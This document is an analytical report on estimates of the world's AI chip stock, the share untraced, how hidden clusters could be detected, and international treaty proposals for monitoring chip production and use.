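Nvidia's chips make up most of the total. The company publishes its revenue every quarter but does not consistently say how many of each chip it sold. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales count, Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch uses Nvidia's remarks to investors to split each quarter's revenue among the chip generations on sale, then divides each part by an estimated average price to approximate the number sold.

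The result depends heavily on the mix of chips. Suppose a company earns $30 billion from H100s at $30,000 each and a newer chip at $40,000 that is 2.5 times as fast. If it sold only H100s, it sold 1 million chips, or 1 million H100e, but if it sold only the newer chip, it sold 750,000, or about 1.9 million H100e. A wrong guess about the mix could change the chip count by a third and the computing power by nearly a factor of two.

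Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has occasionally disclosed total shipments of a chip generation, which Epoch can compare with its estimates. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's chips. Large data centres that use them provide a firm minimum, but the central estimate relies on indirect evidence. The count covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it omits the other Chinese designers, whose chips ChinaTalk estimates at about 204,000 H100e.

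Epoch also checks its total against the supply of wafers, packaging and memory. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that in simulations for 2025, the four large American designers almost never needed more CoWoS packaging than existed, and needed more HBM than existed in about 5% of runs. This test catches overcounts better than undercounts, because the parts in any chips Epoch missed would only add to the supply not accounted for in its total. Converting chips to parts also introduces errors, partly because Nvidia and AMD report their unsold stock in dollars instead of chips.

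Assigning the chips to owners takes further guesswork. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership count starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. These customers, known as hyperscalers, are the American companies Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each one bought, and Epoch adjusts their figures to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' own capital spending. Epoch attributes 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google.

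Large customers also pay less per chip, so a share of revenue understates their share of chips. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar buys them this many times the chips that the average price would suggest:

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

With *h* at about a half and *d* between 5% and 10%, hyperscalers get about 3% to 6% more chips per dollar. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the mix.

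Estimates are much better when a chip owner publishes more data. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, had to disclose its chip count and electrical capacity before it listed its shares. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or about 1.47 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment. For 2025 it published only its capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch estimates from this that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running at the end of the year, with a 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000, or about 3% either way. But Epoch assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. As a check, Epoch calculated that this many chips should have earned $4.93 billion in rent in 2025, and CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

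### Who owns the 20.2 million

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's data links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

These figures are almost certainly in H100e, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 newspaper article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, also refers to "about 20 million AI chips". But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world total, so the total is about 20 million H100e. The Chinese figure can't be a number of chips either, because China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s alone.

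Epoch's other published figures show who the owners are:

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

The first row is 71% of the total, the share Epoch AI gives for the hyperscalers. CoreWeave's figure includes chips it had bought but not yet installed. The first three rows add up to 15.7 million, so the traced chips belong to seven American companies.

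The Chinese row consists of about 400,000 H100e of officially sold Nvidia chips, 700,000 from Huawei and 22,000 from AMD. Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of this row and estimates them separately at 660,000 H100e. It assumes none of these came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they should make up about a fifth of the "Other" row.

Adding the smuggled chips and those from the smaller Chinese designers to the Chinese row gives 2.0 million H100e, about 10% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up, gives China the same share, about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, and the United States 72%. That estimate came out in October 2026 and may include later sales, so the match is only approximate.

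ChinaTalk has tried to check the Chinese total from the demand side, by working out how much computing power China's AI services need. Its second analysis estimates that running models takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working continuously. Allowing for idle time and adding chips for training raises this to about 558,000. The analysis then assumes that only 20% of the whole fleet is working at any moment, which gives the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. This matches the supply-side total, which also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But the match is weak confirmation, because the 20% is a guess from a range of 10% to 30%, and those limits would give 5.6 million and 1.9 million.

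A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader commenting on ChinaTalk's supply-side article, put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) at the end of 2025. This equals about 1.6 million H100e if officials counted operations on 16-bit numbers, as is common, but only about 800,000 if they counted operations on 8-bit numbers. A state joining a treaty would probably declare a total like this, and monitors would first have to find out what it measured.

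Epoch believes that smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the chips in the "Other" row. Another large group is the projects Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which governments outside the United States promote and companies usually own. These projects provided 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Tesla alone has reported 120,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the row, so they estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for. That number is a judgement, and elsewhere they give it as "hundreds of thousands to millions".

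The chips' owners are also much easier to identify than their locations. Epoch has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres that hold about 15% of the total, or 3 million H100e. It looked only for the largest sites, so a determined search would find more. But even for a company as closely watched as Microsoft, the public record doesn't show where most of its chips are.

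These figures are all for the end of 2025, and the stock has since grown quickly. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's research, the peak computing power of all AI chips sold to date rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, 20.2 million H100e would have grown to about 33 million by mid-2026 and would pass 50 million around the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter.

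### What a million missing H100e could compute

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit rate. One million H100s running at 35% of the 16-bit rate would perform about 2.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. Training with 8-bit numbers could double that total, or halve the number of chips needed to reach it.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In three months, the missing million could therefore perform more than five times that much computation. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so larger runs may exist.

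| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days (16-bit) | H100s needed for 90 days (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest limit in treaty proposals | 10^24 | 370 | 180 |
| Ten times that limit | 10^25 | 3,700 | 1,800 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 184,000 | 92,000 |
| Highest limit in treaty proposals | 10^27 | 370,000 | 184,000 |

A run at the lowest limit would need less than 0.04% of the million missing chips. To rule out such a run by counting, a monitor would have to account for the world's 20 million chips to within a few hundred, and no source suggests this is possible. At the highest limit, the count would need to be accurate to within about 2% of the world's stock, which better records might achieve.

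Probably nobody has a million H100e in one place. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch in mid-2026 was the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 700,000 H100e and 1.1 gigawatts of power. A more useful ceiling for a hidden cluster might be the largest site that could go unnoticed.

### What satellites and power records add

Analysts can recognise a site of about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, from its cooling equipment in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe such a site as a building of about 2,000 square metres with a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so towers beside a small building stand out. Below about 5 megawatts, cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers stop being economical,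 and operators use the same air-cooled units as other buildings.

| H100e | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centres at least this large | FLOP in 90 days (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 1,325 to 30,000 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
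| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same, on a much larger scale | – | 2.7 × 10^26 |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary comes from a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails, but the pattern fits what one would expect from the cooling equipment.

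Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so each generation increases the computing capacity of a site that satellites can barely recognise. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 draws 1.47 kilowatts and a B200 draws 2.08 kilowatts, including surrounding equipment, and that a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast. A 10-megawatt computing load could therefore support about 6,800 H100s, or enough B200s to match about 12,000 H100s.

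A state might also spread a run across several sites. A 10^27 run would need 37 sites of 10,000 H100e, and it would be hard to hide all of them. For a 10^24 run, four shipping containers of 100 chips each would be enough.

Electricity records would also help find data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Some factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have similarly flat demand. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts on average, and these could be mistaken for AI data centres from power records alone. At 10 megawatts, a monitor with the records would have perhaps a few thousand sites to check and might be able to visit them all. At 0.1 megawatts, there are millions of mid-sized commercial customers with similar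 loads.

A monitor would need the state's permission to get these records or fly drones over the sites, so in an unwilling state it would mostly be limited to sites above 10 megawatts. Outsiders can still learn a good deal about these larger sites. Epoch, for example, has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

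### How a hidden stock ages

A simple model shows how quickly a hidden stock loses importance as its chips wear out and the rest of the world buys new ones. It tracks the hidden stock from one year to the next:

hidden stock next year = hidden stock × (1 − retirement rate) + leak × new production

This scenario starts with 1 million hidden H100e at the end of 2025, about 5% of the world's 20.2 million. It assumes that a fifth of all chips, hidden or not, retire every year and that 1% of new production leaks into the hidden stock. The 1% rate may be too low, since Epoch estimates that chips smuggled into China in 2025 amounted to about 4% of the world's production that year.

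Production is the remaining input. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the stock has grown at the same rate, about 12 million of the 20.2 million H100e were added in 2025, and the same growth would add 30 million in 2026. The table shows the position at the end of 2028 if production keeps growing at this rate, stays at its 2025 level, or stops.

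| Production after 2025 | Leak | World stock (H100e) | Hidden stock (H100e) | Hidden share | FLOP the hidden stock could perform in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5 times a year | 1% | 280 million | 3.2 million | 1.1% | 8.7 × 10^27 |
| Grows 2.5 times a year | None | 280 million | 0.5 million | 0.2% | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Stays at 12 million a year | 1% | 40 million | 0.8 million | 2.0% | 2.2 × 10^27 |
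| Stays at 12 million a year | None | 40 million | 0.5 million | 1.3% | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| Stops | None | 10 million | 0.5 million | 5.0% | 1.4 × 10^27 |

With growth and a 1% leak, the hidden share falls to 2.4% after one year and 1.5% after two, then settles near 1% because it approaches the leak rate. At a 4% leak it would hardly fall. Even at 1%, the hidden stock more than triples in three years. If a treaty's success were measured by the percentage of chips unaccounted for, it would appear to improve while unmonitored computing power rose.

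Without a leak, the hidden stock shrinks at the same rate in every scenario, so its share of the world's chips differs only with the size of the rest of the stock. If production stops, the share stays at 5% for as long as the chips last.

The absolute amount of computing power determines whether a forbidden run is possible. If a fifth of the remaining chips are retired each year without replacement, a stock of one million H100e becomes too small to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 90 days with 16-bit numbers after about four and a half years. For a 10^24 FLOP run, it takes about 35 years. The 35-year figure stretches the model well beyond what it can support, since most chips would have broken down long before then, but an owner would need to keep only a few hundred of the million working. Owners could also make chips last longer by storing them unused.

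If chips leak at a constant rate, the hidden stock eventually settles at the annual leak divided by the retirement rate, because retirements then balance new arrivals. A leak of 121,000 H100e a year, or 1% of production at the 2025 level, would produce a hidden stock of about 600,000. Keeping the stock below the 370,000 needed for a 10^27 run would require a leak of less than about 73,000 a year, or 0.6% of production. Preventing a 10^24 run would require a leak of less than about 73 H100e a year.

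Chips age faster for some uses than for others. The peak computing power of all chips sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but Epoch estimates that their capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, rose 4.6-fold, because Blackwell systems have faster memory and better links between chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the GB300, a recent Blackwell system, has eight times the capacity of an H200 per chip for running agents. In a test with one real model, the GB300 reached only about half the speed Epoch had calculated, so its true advantage may be smaller. Even so, a hidden stock of old chips would lose ground faster in running agents than in training.

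The missing million chips would also fall behind in training if the leading developers kept scaling up. Epoch finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, within about a year of Grok 4's record, the largest declared run would use more computation than the missing million could supply in 90 days. If an agreement held declared runs at or below today's size, a cheat with the same ageing chips would keep the advantage.

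### What private sales records would settle

Companies' private records could remove most of the errors in Epoch's count of chips up to their first sale. Nvidia's invoices would show how many of each model it sold and at what price, so Epoch would not have to estimate the product mix and discounts. Private records would also help resolve contradictory reports. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Blackwell chips for a data centre in Texas, but Epoch calculates that so many would cost about $20 billion. The order would show whether the higher figure includes more chips or other equipment. Old invoices would improve the estimate of chips that existed when the count began. For example, Epoch can say only that China bought between 10% and 20% of Nvidia's A100s before the 2022 controls.

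An auditor would need delivery records from server makers like Supermicro and Dell, as well as Nvidia's invoices, to identify the owners, because Nvidia sells much of its hardware to such companies, which sell it on. With both, the auditor could probably name the owners of most of the chips in the "Other" row. They could also correct the timing, because Nvidia counts a sale when the chips reach the server maker, weeks or months before a data centre switches them on. A warehouse count would add Nvidia's unsold stock, which Epoch's totals exclude. That stock was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30% of Nvidia's recent quarterly sales.

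None of these records would cover Huawei's output or correct a false buyer's name, so an audit that traced every chip in them to a first owner might even make the count look more complete than it was.

Comparing the records of two countries can expose some of this. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If all the unmatched servers held AI chips and sold at the average price in the Supermicro case, they would amount to about 180,000 H100e. The evidence came from China's customs service, which had less reason to hide the trade than the exporters did. It would have more reason to hide imports under a treaty that capped China's total.

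Trade records also depend on how carefully the sender fills in the form. C4ADS (2026) found $13.4 million worth of diverted chips in just 50 shipments. It covered only six months of government records and counted a shipment only if the documents named the chips, so it says the true volume is almost certainly higher.

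## Treaty proposals that rely on monitoring chip factories

Several research groups have drafted agreements that would require companies to open their chip records to a foreign monitor. No company has a general duty to do this now. Most of the drafts would track new AI chips from the factory onward, and all of them add checks on how the chips are used.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that nearly every other state would eventually join. Scher and colleagues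 accept that the political will for this does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

### The article on chip production

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders, publishes a treaty text with notes on each article. According to the notes on Article VI, which covers chip production, monitoring should start with HBM production and the fabrication of logic dies, then continue through packaging, testing and server assembly. Monitors would also track key inputs such as EUV machines.

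The notes argue that this would hardly affect other industries, because today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amounts of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. That description fits Nvidia's main products, but it might not fit Huawei's Ascend 950PR, since Epoch AI suspects that its memory is closer to the kind used in phones. The notes accept that the definition would have to change as chip designs change.

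Parties to the treaty could normally sell AI chips to one another, but not to states outside it. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter. Parties could sell it only to other parties, and could not presume approval, because a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a factory can produce chips for many. A state might join the treaty, build up a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraw.

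Access to chips is therefore the main reward for joining. States outside the treaty could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would check how they were used, though the notes suggest banning such rentals too if necessary. Access to chips may not tempt every state, as Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of licensed H200s suggests.

If monitors could not prevent smuggling, the fallback would be to stop making AI chips. This would leave no new chips to divert, but the world would lose the benefits of using them. Someone would also have to check that the factories had closed or were making only other products. SMIC makes phone processors and Ascend dies on the same process, so if it kept making the phone processors, inspectors would need to see its wafers. China would then have to consent to as much as it would under monitoring.

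The draft tries to address the problem that the United States would hold much of the evidence about its own chips. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and the treaty text assigns the monitoring of chips in use to a new agency called ISIA. The United States and China would sit on the agreement's governing council and could also gather information independently. China would not have to rely on the US government's assurances about Nvidia's figures, though it would still need access to the suppliers to test them.

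### Why the draft does not stop at the factory

Scher and colleagues consider the objection that new chips will soon outnumber old ones by so much that finding the old ones will be unnecessary. They reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total, and the figures for the missing million H100e support this.

The coalition would therefore search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblower tips and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspect sites. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

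Scher and colleagues do not trust voluntary declarations, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They also do not think software could replace a physical search yet. Chips that report their own location or activity are at an early stage, and the owner of a hidden chip could refuse to install the software update.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they also have to learn what the chips are doing. Article VII of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* would require parties to accept continuous on-site checks, which could include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators might also have to declare the jobs they ran so that the agency could repeat some of them and compare the results.

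The agency could also slow the connections between chips. Chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, whereas running a finished model usually needs less communication between machines. With slow enough links, a data centre could still answer users' questions but would struggle to train a large model. If the agency still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

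Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, a very intrusive measure that is separate from counting chips. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability threefold each year. At that rate, a computation limit set today would be 100 times too generous in just over four years. They think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

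### Where each proposal sets its limit

How well these checks must work depends on the size of the run the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify limits. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The H100 figures in the table use 16-bit numbers.

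| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Limits on the size of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licensed above 100 H100s, banned above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licensed above 1,000 H100s, banned above 100,000 |

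The MIRI draft also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both would exceed the draft's limit for new models, though neither was among the largest training runs of 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system.

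Limits on cluster size give inspectors time by slowing down large training runs. A training run on 16 H100s at 35% of peak speed would pass the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold in three weeks but take almost six years to reach the ban threshold. A 10^27 FLOP run would take nine years on a cluster at Miotti's cap and about 11 months on one at Aguirre's. Anyone who wanted to finish sooner would have to exceed the cap, and a larger cluster is easier to find.

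Miotti's cap of 10,000 H100s happens to match the size at which data centres become reliably recognisable in satellite images, but a training run at the MIRI draft's limit would need far fewer chips.

### Chip directories and the consent they need

The idea of a register of AI chips is older than these treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an early example, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), for the principle of tracking each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging until it is installed in a controlled facility. This produces a directory of each chip's owner and location. Shavit also proposed ways for a developer to prove what it had trained without revealing its secrets, and for a verifier to rerun declared work.

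For chips made abroad, suppliers could start the directory without the host state. They would need its help to keep the entries correct, because someone must confirm that each chip arrived and has not moved since. Supermicro's sales to Company-1 show what can happen without this check.

Researchers disagree about how useful it is to look for data centres as well. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips, partly because developers are learning to divide a training run among many sites. So far, the largest successful decentralised run has been about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If the leading scale means a run like xAI's Grok 4, that would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far below a limit of 10^27 but already about half the MIRI draft's limit.

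The case for each method depends on the compute limit. At 10^27 FLOP, a search for buildings would probably find some of a violator's chips, and satellites can search without anyone's permission. At 10^24 FLOP, monitors would depend on records of where chips went.

Some proposals focus mainly on checking how chips are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), led by Mauricio Baker, proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that if one failed, the others might still detect a violation. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the proposal includes production tracking and a register of chip locations, but not factory inspections.

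*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes factory inspections. Harack expects verification to be workable for some rules but to face severe political difficulty for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A chip directory would be of limited use for these devices because they move around and their owners have military reasons to hide them.

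| Proposal | Checks on chip production | What the host state must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Tracking of each new chip | Confirmation of where chips are, and checks on declared training |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tracking and factory inspections | Inspectors who count chips, and cameras or location signals |
| Baker and colleagues | Tracking | Inspectors, cameras, monitoring devices and repeat runs |
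| Harack | Tracking and factory inspections | Inspectors, cameras, monitoring devices and challenge inspections |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Tracking, production caps and equipment controls | All large clusters in monitored sites, with power cut where checks fail |

A host state with chip factories would also have to accept the checks in the middle column. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Aguirre's proposal has no inspectors and relies on proof of training and on chips that can be switched off remotely. None of the proposals relies on counting chips at the factory alone.

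### Does tracking new chips stay workable?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into keeping new chips inside the monitoring system, finding hidden chips that already exist, and preventing misuse of known chips. They conclude that only the search for hidden chips becomes unworkable as the forbidden training run gets smaller, because small sites escape notice while chips leaving TSMC are recorded regardless of order size.

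They also point out that monitors who successfully track all new chips have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement. After that, the hidden stock can only shrink. This is a good argument for starting to count new chips early, even before anyone agrees on limits.

Under their system for new chips, monitors track every chip to a controlled facility, states presume that any transfer outside the system is forbidden, and any factory they cannot track must stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the shutdown rule to weaken as the limit on training runs falls, because small forbidden runs might need only a small secret factory. They think such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

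However, the other two parts may also depend on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a cheat who needs fewer chips can more easily steal them in transit, but they find no cluster size at which tracking fails. The number of chips that can leak without undermining an agreement shrinks in proportion to the limit. A 10^27 FLOP run needs about 370,000 H100s for 90 days, and a 10^24 FLOP run needs about 370. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China, 290,000 H100 equivalents, is nearly 800 times what the smaller run needs.

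Those smugglers were evading American export rules, which included no register and no check at the destination. A treaty that inspected every delivery should do much better, but it would have to cut smuggling by a factor of several hundred to enforce the lower limit. There is no evidence from experience that a chip-tracking system can do that.

Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that states have put the system into effect. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and say that these may prevent verification before any technical limit does. This assumption matters most for China's own factories. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and finer to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, and write that Huawei is building its own factories, some of them outside the export controls. They calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if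 it used all its advanced lines for them.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that in the worst case the world could halt chip production, because only a handful of factories would have to stop. Taiwan could stop TSMC, but only China could stop SMIC without force. Their conclusion that tracking stays workable is therefore reasonable for imported chips but much weaker for a host state that makes its own.

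The limit would also have to keep falling if research continued. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run that needs 370,000 H100s today would need about 10,000 after three and a third years. By then, enforcing an agreement that began with the most generous of the four limits would require finding sites that satellites can barely recognise.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a story about the years to 2040, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree to control AI together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Unlike the MIRI draft, their agreement lets companies keep training larger models, up to a limit that both countries raise together.

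In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, summarises how the two states would control chips. The two governments would order the designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check. They would trace existing chips through customer records and move almost all of them to data centres that the other side could inspect.

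Buyers would have to register and would need permission to resell their chips. The chips would eventually contain software that let either government stop them, so neither would have to trust the other's promises. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

In a summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. They put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But outsiders have not found all the data centres that states could declare, as Epoch's partial map of sites shows.

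The remaining 1% is also a lot of computing power. One per cent of the 20.2 million H100e in Epoch's count is about 200,000, which could perform about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than Grok 4's training run used.

Plan A can tolerate a remainder of this size because it lets the declared stock grow. In one branch of the story, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. According to Alexander, the group calculated that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The MIRI draft cannot rely on this, because it keeps declared runs small. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could put a cheat well ahead of a rival that had stopped training, even if it might not worry one that was training on millions.

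### Objections to Plan A

Some critics think the plan focuses too much on hardware. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest equipment, and that controls on large data centres would no longer prevent anything if they published it. The commenter wanted laws against sharing such discoveries, similar to the secrecy rules for military radar.

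Others replied that the plan does try to slow the search for better methods, by getting most of its progress from additional chips. One estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on having a lot of computing power for testing, which would make a breakthrough with little computing power unlikely. Another pointed out that secrecy could backfire. If Chinese and American officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient method and either could use it in secret.

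The plan bans companies from releasing the weights of new models but requires them to publish the research behind them. Alexander says this would let any company with equal computing power build a comparable model, which would stop one firm or state from dominating. A covert project would also get the research free and would lack only the chips. The plan therefore depends more on the chip count than a ban on research would.

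A variant raised in the same discussion would let research continue but restrict the supply of chips much more severely. Its proponent thought this alone might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The variant would rely even more on monitoring chip factories, and each hidden chip would be more valuable.

Another objection is that the states that own the factories may not cooperate. Alexander says the chip supply is easy to control because all the important companies are in the United States, China or countries that the two can direct. The Dutch government's reaction to the MATCH Act suggests otherwise, even though that bill proposed only export restrictions, not foreign auditors. Rodriguez and Cox say the agreement would begin with the United States and China, and the other countries in the supply chain would join eventually. But TSMC's records would be needed on the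 first day, so Taiwan would have to cooperate before it had a formal say.

China would have its own reasons to keep auditors out of SMIC. They would see its yields, its supply of spare parts and which foreign machines it could not replace, and this would help Washington design better export controls. Friedman argues more generally in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side must trust the other not to use inspections for spying. He adds that both must trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, so he rejects the label "trustless" for the plan. He also notes that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

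Friedman's list also applies to the MIRI draft and to any count that starts from an opening declaration. If the number of chips recorded and the number found differed by 50,000, as they did at Megaspeed, someone would have to decide whether to call the gap a mistake or a violation, and the two governments would have opposite interests in the answer.

Some people object to the controls themselves and fear a surveillance state. Alexander replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines in much the same way, by registering and inspecting factories and pharmacies. He also points out that hardly anyone complained about the conditions Washington set for H200 sales in January 2026. But those conditions applied to licensed sales to China, whereas Plan A would cover every large buyer, including American ones.

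The rules would mostly not apply to ordinary computers. According to Astral Codex Ten, by the plan's estimate a cheat would have to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which no government could do secretly. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, limits on production or a redesign of the chips to prevent AI training would be considered.

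Some of the groundwork does not require a treaty. IFP recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security keep track of sales of American chips, and that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The United States can keep better sales records on its own, and they would improve the estimate of China's opening stock of chips even if the dialogue fails.
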